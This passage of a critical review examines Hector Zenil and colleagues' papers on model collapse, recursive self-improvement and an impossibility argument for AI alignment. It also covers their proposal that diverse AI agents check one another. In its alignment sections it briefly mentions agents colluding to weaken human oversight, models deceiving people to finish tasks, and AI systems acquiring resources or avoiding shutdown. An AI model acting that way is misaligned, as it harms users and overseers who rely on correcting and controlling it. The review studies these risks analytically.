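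Random changes can also reduce diversity. If a rare word is missing from the sample, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the word never reappears. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random draws differ. With samples of size N, diversity shrinks on average by a factor of 1 - 1/N per generation. If N is 100, about 37% of the original diversity remains on average after 100 generations. This is a simple case of model collapse, the degeneration that can occur when models train on their own output. Neural networks do not simply copy frequencies, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how fast a language model would degrade.

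Data from outside can correct the model. Suppose a share α of each generation's training data comes from the real distribution P and the rest from the current model Q. If the next model fits this mix perfectly, then

new Q - P = (1 - α)(Q - P)

so each generation removes a share α of the remaining error. Now let α = 1/(t + 2), where t counts the generations from zero. The shares of outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the error left after n generations is

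1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

After 99 generations, outside data make up only 1% of the mix, but the error has also fallen to 1% of its original size. If the share shrinks too fast, as with α = 1/(t + 2)², about half the error remains forever. This happens because the shares in the second series have a finite sum, while those in the first add up to infinity.

This calculation contradicts the January 2026 version of the paper, in which the researchers claimed that a model would collapse if its share of outside data fell towards zero. They called a share above zero "not a temporary bootstrap but a permanent necessity". They have since withdrawn that claim as too strong.

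They also withdraw the claim that searching for short programs escapes the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. They now argue that a search can make existing information usable. Given the same digits of pi, for example, a longer search might find the rule that generates them. This position is consistent with the theorem and makes a more defensible case for the methods Zenil helped to develop.

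### Experiments with outside checks

The current version adds two experiments on 48 target rules, chosen from 11,250 rules that generate binary sequences. In the experiment on self-improvement, a program searched for a rule that fitted eight known bits and then added one bit in each of 14 rounds. In the self-training condition, the program took the new bit from the rule it currently favoured. In another, the researchers revealed the true value of a bit at a random position. In a third, the program requested the bit that its leading candidate rules left most uncertain.

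After self-training, the program predicted the next 64 bits with an accuracy of 0.538, barely better than guessing, and identified the true rule for 2.1% of the targets. Random outside checks raised these figures to 0.990 and 87.5%, and chosen checks raised them to 1.000 and 100%. In all three conditions, the program's favoured rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement did not indicate whether the program was improving.

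A program predictably does better when someone gives it correct answers, so the comparison between the two kinds of check is more informative. Choosing the questions cut the average time to find the rule from 7.25 rounds to 5.04. In the self-training condition, the program already searched through explicit rules and still made no progress, so the experiment supports the need for outside evidence better than it supports the need for symbolic models.

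The other experiment kept the data fixed. Each method received 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. Four of the methods averaged the predictions of candidate rules that fitted the data, but weighted the rules differently.

| Method | Accuracy | True rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every candidate rule | 0.748 | 16.7% |
| Weights from pyCDM, a complexity estimate | 0.717 | 37.5% |
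| Weights from program length | 0.654 | 10.4% |
| Weights from BDM | 0.643 | 27.1% |
| Small Transformer | 0.544 | 0% |

The experiment used a tiny two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned only from the 16 bits, while the other methods started with a list of candidate rules. Zenil and colleagues say they did not intend the Transformer to represent a frontier model.

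The most accurate method had no preference for short programs, although the paper is about Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. This may be partly because the researchers took equal numbers of targets from four families of rules instead of favouring the shortest rules. They conclude that the experiment supports access to explicit rules more than any particular way of weighting them.

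### Is self-improvement "not near"?

The paper's title says that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building, altering and testing explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal graphs. This definition does not require a separate symbolic module, so a Transformer that wrote programs, tested them with tools, revised them after failures and kept the improvements would qualify.

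In January the researchers wrote that current language models remained on a path to collapse. They now write that frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, incorporate model synthesis and "are no longer purely statistical LLMs", though they still consider these systems limited. If the leading systems already do some of what the title says is needed, the title no longer gives much reason to think that self-improvement is far off. The paper derives no date or probability for general intelligence or a singularity.

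Evidence from inside a leading developer also makes it hard to read "not near" as a forecast. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

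In I. J. Good's 1960s version of an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a better machine, which is better still at designing machines. A doubled pace doesn't yet amount to that. It could be the start of such a process or a one-off gain from useful tools. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The estimate does not contradict the paper's conditional claim either, because AI research offers plenty of outside checks. Researchers can test code and measure whether a new training method improves results. Zenil and colleagues give similar examples of loops to which their objection doesn't apply: a model that runs its code against a trusted benchmark, submits a proof to a sound checker or learns from a laboratory measurement. The mathematical agents that wrote their proofs in Lean also have such a check, though only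 within mathematics.

The condition is harder to meet when no test captures what people want. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing, and a proof checker cannot check whether someone has formalised the right theorem. Developers can ask another model to judge the work, but that model may make the same mistakes as the first. In the study of 26 checkpoints, the models' departures from the program mixtures were correlated at 0.47 within a family and 0.29 across families. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and part of the correlation may come from how they fitted the data. If models share errors, adding AI judges will not necessarily make a loop more reliable.

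METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to check. The choice of a research question is harder to check because the result that would show whether it was good may take months to arrive. Zenil and colleagues consider it unresolved whether current systems have a general enough way to build and test models for such changing domains.

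## Alignment and AI risk

Zenil doubts that language models alone will reach general intelligence, but he argues that nobody could fully control a system that did. He makes this case in a paper on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), with Zenil as senior author, posted *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* in May 2025, and *PNAS Nexus* published a shorter version in April 2026. The researchers claim to prove that perfect alignment is impossible, and they propose that AI systems with different goals should keep one another in check.

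### The impossibility argument

The researchers do not define perfect alignment formally. They treat it as a guarantee that humans can predict an advanced system's behaviour and keep it within safe limits. Their argument, which they set out most fully in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, runs as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system must be computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program given enough time and memory. Weaker systems can be predictable, but they cannot express enough. The researchers' example is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication.
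2. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms. A universal AI system will meet such statements and have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable.
3. Any system that people add to control the AI will be incomplete too, so no finite stack of controllers can guarantee predictability.
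4. No algorithm can decide, for every AI agent, whether its outputs will eventually settle down.

The last step relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The researchers imagine an agent that runs some program M in the background. The agent's outputs keep changing while M runs and stay the same once it stops. A test that could tell, for every agent, whether its outputs will eventually stop changing would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. They conclude that AI behaviour is "ultimately unpredictable, irreducible, and uncontrollable".

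The construction with M is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it's still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, an agent that answers "no" to everything has stable outputs. Whether a program will ever delete a file is also undecidable in general, yet programmers have proved strong guarantees about particular operating-system kernels. The researchers extend their result to "any LLM AI agent", but they built their example to contain the halting problem. Developers can instead choose designs that they can verify.

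Gödel's theorem produces particular statements that a given set of axioms cannot prove, but the argument does not show that the safety of a given AI system is one of them. Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer that runs deterministically without new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so whether it stops is computable in principle, though often not in practice. Proving that a modern language model is safe would still be extremely hard, because the model is huge and nobody has a precise specification of human values.

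A system is not misaligned just because nobody can prove that it is aligned. It might never do any harm, even though nobody could have proved this in advance.

The theorem is also about stability, which is different from alignment. An agent that alternates forever between "hello" and "good morning" never stabilizes but is harmless, while one that always recommends the same poison is stable. One could repair the proof with an agent that does something harmful if and only if M stops. The repaired proof would show that no general test can identify every harmful agent, but it would not rule out proving particular systems safe.

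The researchers also draw incompatible conclusions from undecidability. In the supplement, they write that undecidability makes steering an AI system "equally impossible". In the journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), they conclude that it allows humans or friendly AI systems to counteract harmful ones, a remedy that would fail if steering were impossible.

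The paper does not address these objections. Zenil came closest to answering them in a PsyPost interview, which Dolan (2026) reported in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem*. He said that the result "does not mean AI safety is hopeless" and that perfect, permanent alignment is too strong an ideal. Read this way, the argument is a reasonable warning against absolute guarantees, but it leaves open how close developers can get to that ideal. He also called some misalignment "unavoidable" in sufficiently general systems, but the proof does not establish this.

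### AI systems that check one another

The researchers instead propose "agentic neurodivergence", which means deliberately giving AI agents different objectives. One agent might follow strict rules, another might maximise good outcomes, and others might seek truth or novelty. If one agent starts to behave harmfully, the others are supposed to counterbalance it. No central system coordinates them, because such a system would be another agent that nobody could fully control.

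The argument for safety in numbers is that the probability of all agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. Suppose each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of becoming harmful. The chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.9^5, or about 41%, and it rises with each additional agent. The proposal therefore depends on whether the other agents can stop a harmful one before it does irreversible damage, which the calculation does not address.

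The calculation also assumes that the agents fail independently, but related language models tend to share errors. If a common flaw has a 1% chance of making all the agents harmful, the chance of a joint failure is at least 1%, however many agents there are. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the proprietary models in their experiment had similar ethical profiles. Different objectives don't guarantee independence either, because agents with quite different goals could collude if each would benefit from weaker human oversight.

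Variety among models can still help, since a model with different weaknesses may catch mistakes that a copy would miss. How much it helps depends on how often the models fail together, which the researchers did not measure.

### Ten debates between language models

The researchers had language models debate ten questions, on topics including universal basic income, genetic enhancement, factory farming, euthanasia, free speech and surveillance. The models took turns commenting, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. They ran the debates with two groups of models and analysed 1,029 comments.

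The group the researchers call proprietary included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, along with LLaMA and Mistral, which are better known as open-weight families. A human expert in AI ethics joined these debates to provoke the models and challenge their commitment to human interests. The other group consisted of open models such as Qwen, OpenChat and Dolphin-Phi. In this group, the researchers prompted two models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to act as the provocateurs. It is unclear exactly which open models took part, because the supplement's list does not match the names in the results.

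To detect changes of opinion, the researchers calculated an Opinion Stability Index for each comment, weighting meaning at 40%, complexity at 30% and emotional tone at 30%. They counted a large enough drop in the index as a change of opinion. They attributed a change to a provocateur if the provocateur had recently made a similar comment, or if shifts in the provocateur's comments correlated with shifts in the index.

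| | "Proprietary" models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two AI models |
| Most clusters of similar comments | 5 | More than 12 |
| Change in meaning between consecutive comments (0 = none) | Mostly below 0.4 | Up to 1.0 |
| Opinion changes attributed to provocateurs, where any occurred (per model and topic) | 1–2 | Up to 3–5 |
| Agreements minus disagreements | 123 | 90 |

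The tone stayed mostly positive in both groups. LLaMA was the most easily influenced of the proprietary models, and OpenChat of the open ones. The researchers conclude that open models produce a more diverse and therefore more resilient ecosystem.

The experiment can't show whether openness caused the difference, or compare human with AI persuasion, because the groups differed in openness, in the number of provocateurs and in whether the provocateurs were human. The researchers acknowledge that having two provocateurs probably increased the variation among the open models. In the longer preprint, *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), they write that the proprietary models were more sensitive to human intervention, although no human provocateur took part in the open models' debates.

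The index is also a questionable measure of opinion. For the complexity part, the researchers convert each comment to binary and apply BDM to blocks of four bits. Only 16 such blocks exist, and a long English comment will usually contain all of them, so the estimate mostly reflects the comment's length. Repeating the whole comment adds one bit for each of the 16 blocks without changing the opinion. The meaning part compares a comment with the recent conversation, so a model that sticks to its position while the others move on could appear unstable. The researchers themselves checked the measures against a sample of debates, without outside raters. They also used ChatGPT, one of the debaters, to classify the comments by risk.

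Even if the open models did change their opinions more, this would not necessarily make them safer. The provocateurs were arguing for extreme positions, so yielding to them could be a weakness. The researchers respond that a stubborn model would be harder to correct if it already had bad aims. That is a fair concern, but a safe model should accept correction from the people responsible for it and resist manipulation by others. The experiment did not test whether any model could do both. Research on other AI agents also suggests that being easy to influence can be helpful or harmful. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found that agents based on language models were typically much more sensitive than people to how choices were presented, and that some cues led the agents to better decisions and others to worse ones.

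The opinions a model expresses in a debate may also be a poor guide to how it acts. A model can condemn deception in conversation and still deceive someone when that helps it finish a task. The researchers describe a simulated environment with resources and cooperative tasks, but their reported results come from the debates. No agent had to stop another from causing harm, so the central proposal remains untested.

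Zenil said in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (14 April 2026) that the work showed openness, diversity and tolerance were "technically advantageous" as well as morally desirable. He was more cautious in the PsyPost interview on 1 May, calling the results "a proof of principle, not ... a finished governance blueprint", and the experiment supports at most this weaker claim.

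### Zenil's views on AI risk

Zenil has long doubted that language models alone will lead to general intelligence. In *Oxford Immune Algorithmics founder*, a guest article for Computer Weekly that appears to date from 2023 or 2024, he wrote that learning how language works is different from understanding intelligence, and that language models seemed to lack what planning requires. He thought combining them with symbolic systems could produce general intelligence. When King's College London announced SuperARC in April 2025, he said advanced chatbots could fail at basic abstraction and prediction.

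He is much more optimistic about AI as a whole. According to the same announcement, he believed that a form of superintelligence not based solely on language models would transform healthcare. The announcement also advertised his talk "How Artificial Super Intelligence Will Solve Human Disease". A year later, in King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), he predicted systems that "will actively do science without a scientist in the loop".

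Zenil's guest article dismissed as hype the idea that AI would surpass human intelligence "in no time". In 2026, Zenil and colleagues claimed only that the singularity was not near without symbolic model synthesis.

Zenil and his co-authors think advanced AI is unlikely to develop an intention to harm people. In the July 2025 version of the alignment preprint, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that AI has no evolutionary history and so no innate need to survive, reproduce or compete for resources. They consider human misuse the most plausible route to harm, "including risks to humanity as a species". They also allow that AI systems might develop values of their own that people could not understand. In the April 2026 journal version, they omit the phrase about the species but still call misuse the primary risk.

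The argument about drives does not address a common worry about advanced AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which the paper cites, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. It could therefore have reason to do both without fear, greed or malice. The researchers' confidence about intent is also difficult to reconcile with their impossibility argument. If nobody can predict how a sufficiently advanced system will behave, it is hard to be confident that it won't become dangerous.

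Zenil's recommendations are general. In April 2026, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues advised organisations to disclose the constraints they place on their models, balance safety with adaptability, and avoid relying on a single approach to alignment. They also said that open models need more governance to reduce the risk of misalignment. In May, Zenil called for "oversight, diversity, and mutual constraint" and said that developers should not let AI systems behave without restriction.

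In these papers, articles and interviews, Zenil gives no probability of human extinction and takes no position on any particular law, licensing scheme or pause in AI development. Web searches for his views on AI risk found no relevant posts on X. His former role as a policy adviser at the Alan Turing Institute does not show what regulation he would support.

Zenil doubts that AI will want to harm people, but "sceptic of existential risk" is a poor label for him. He has co-written a paper that treats misuse as a possible threat to humanity, and he believes that nobody can fully control a sufficiently general system.
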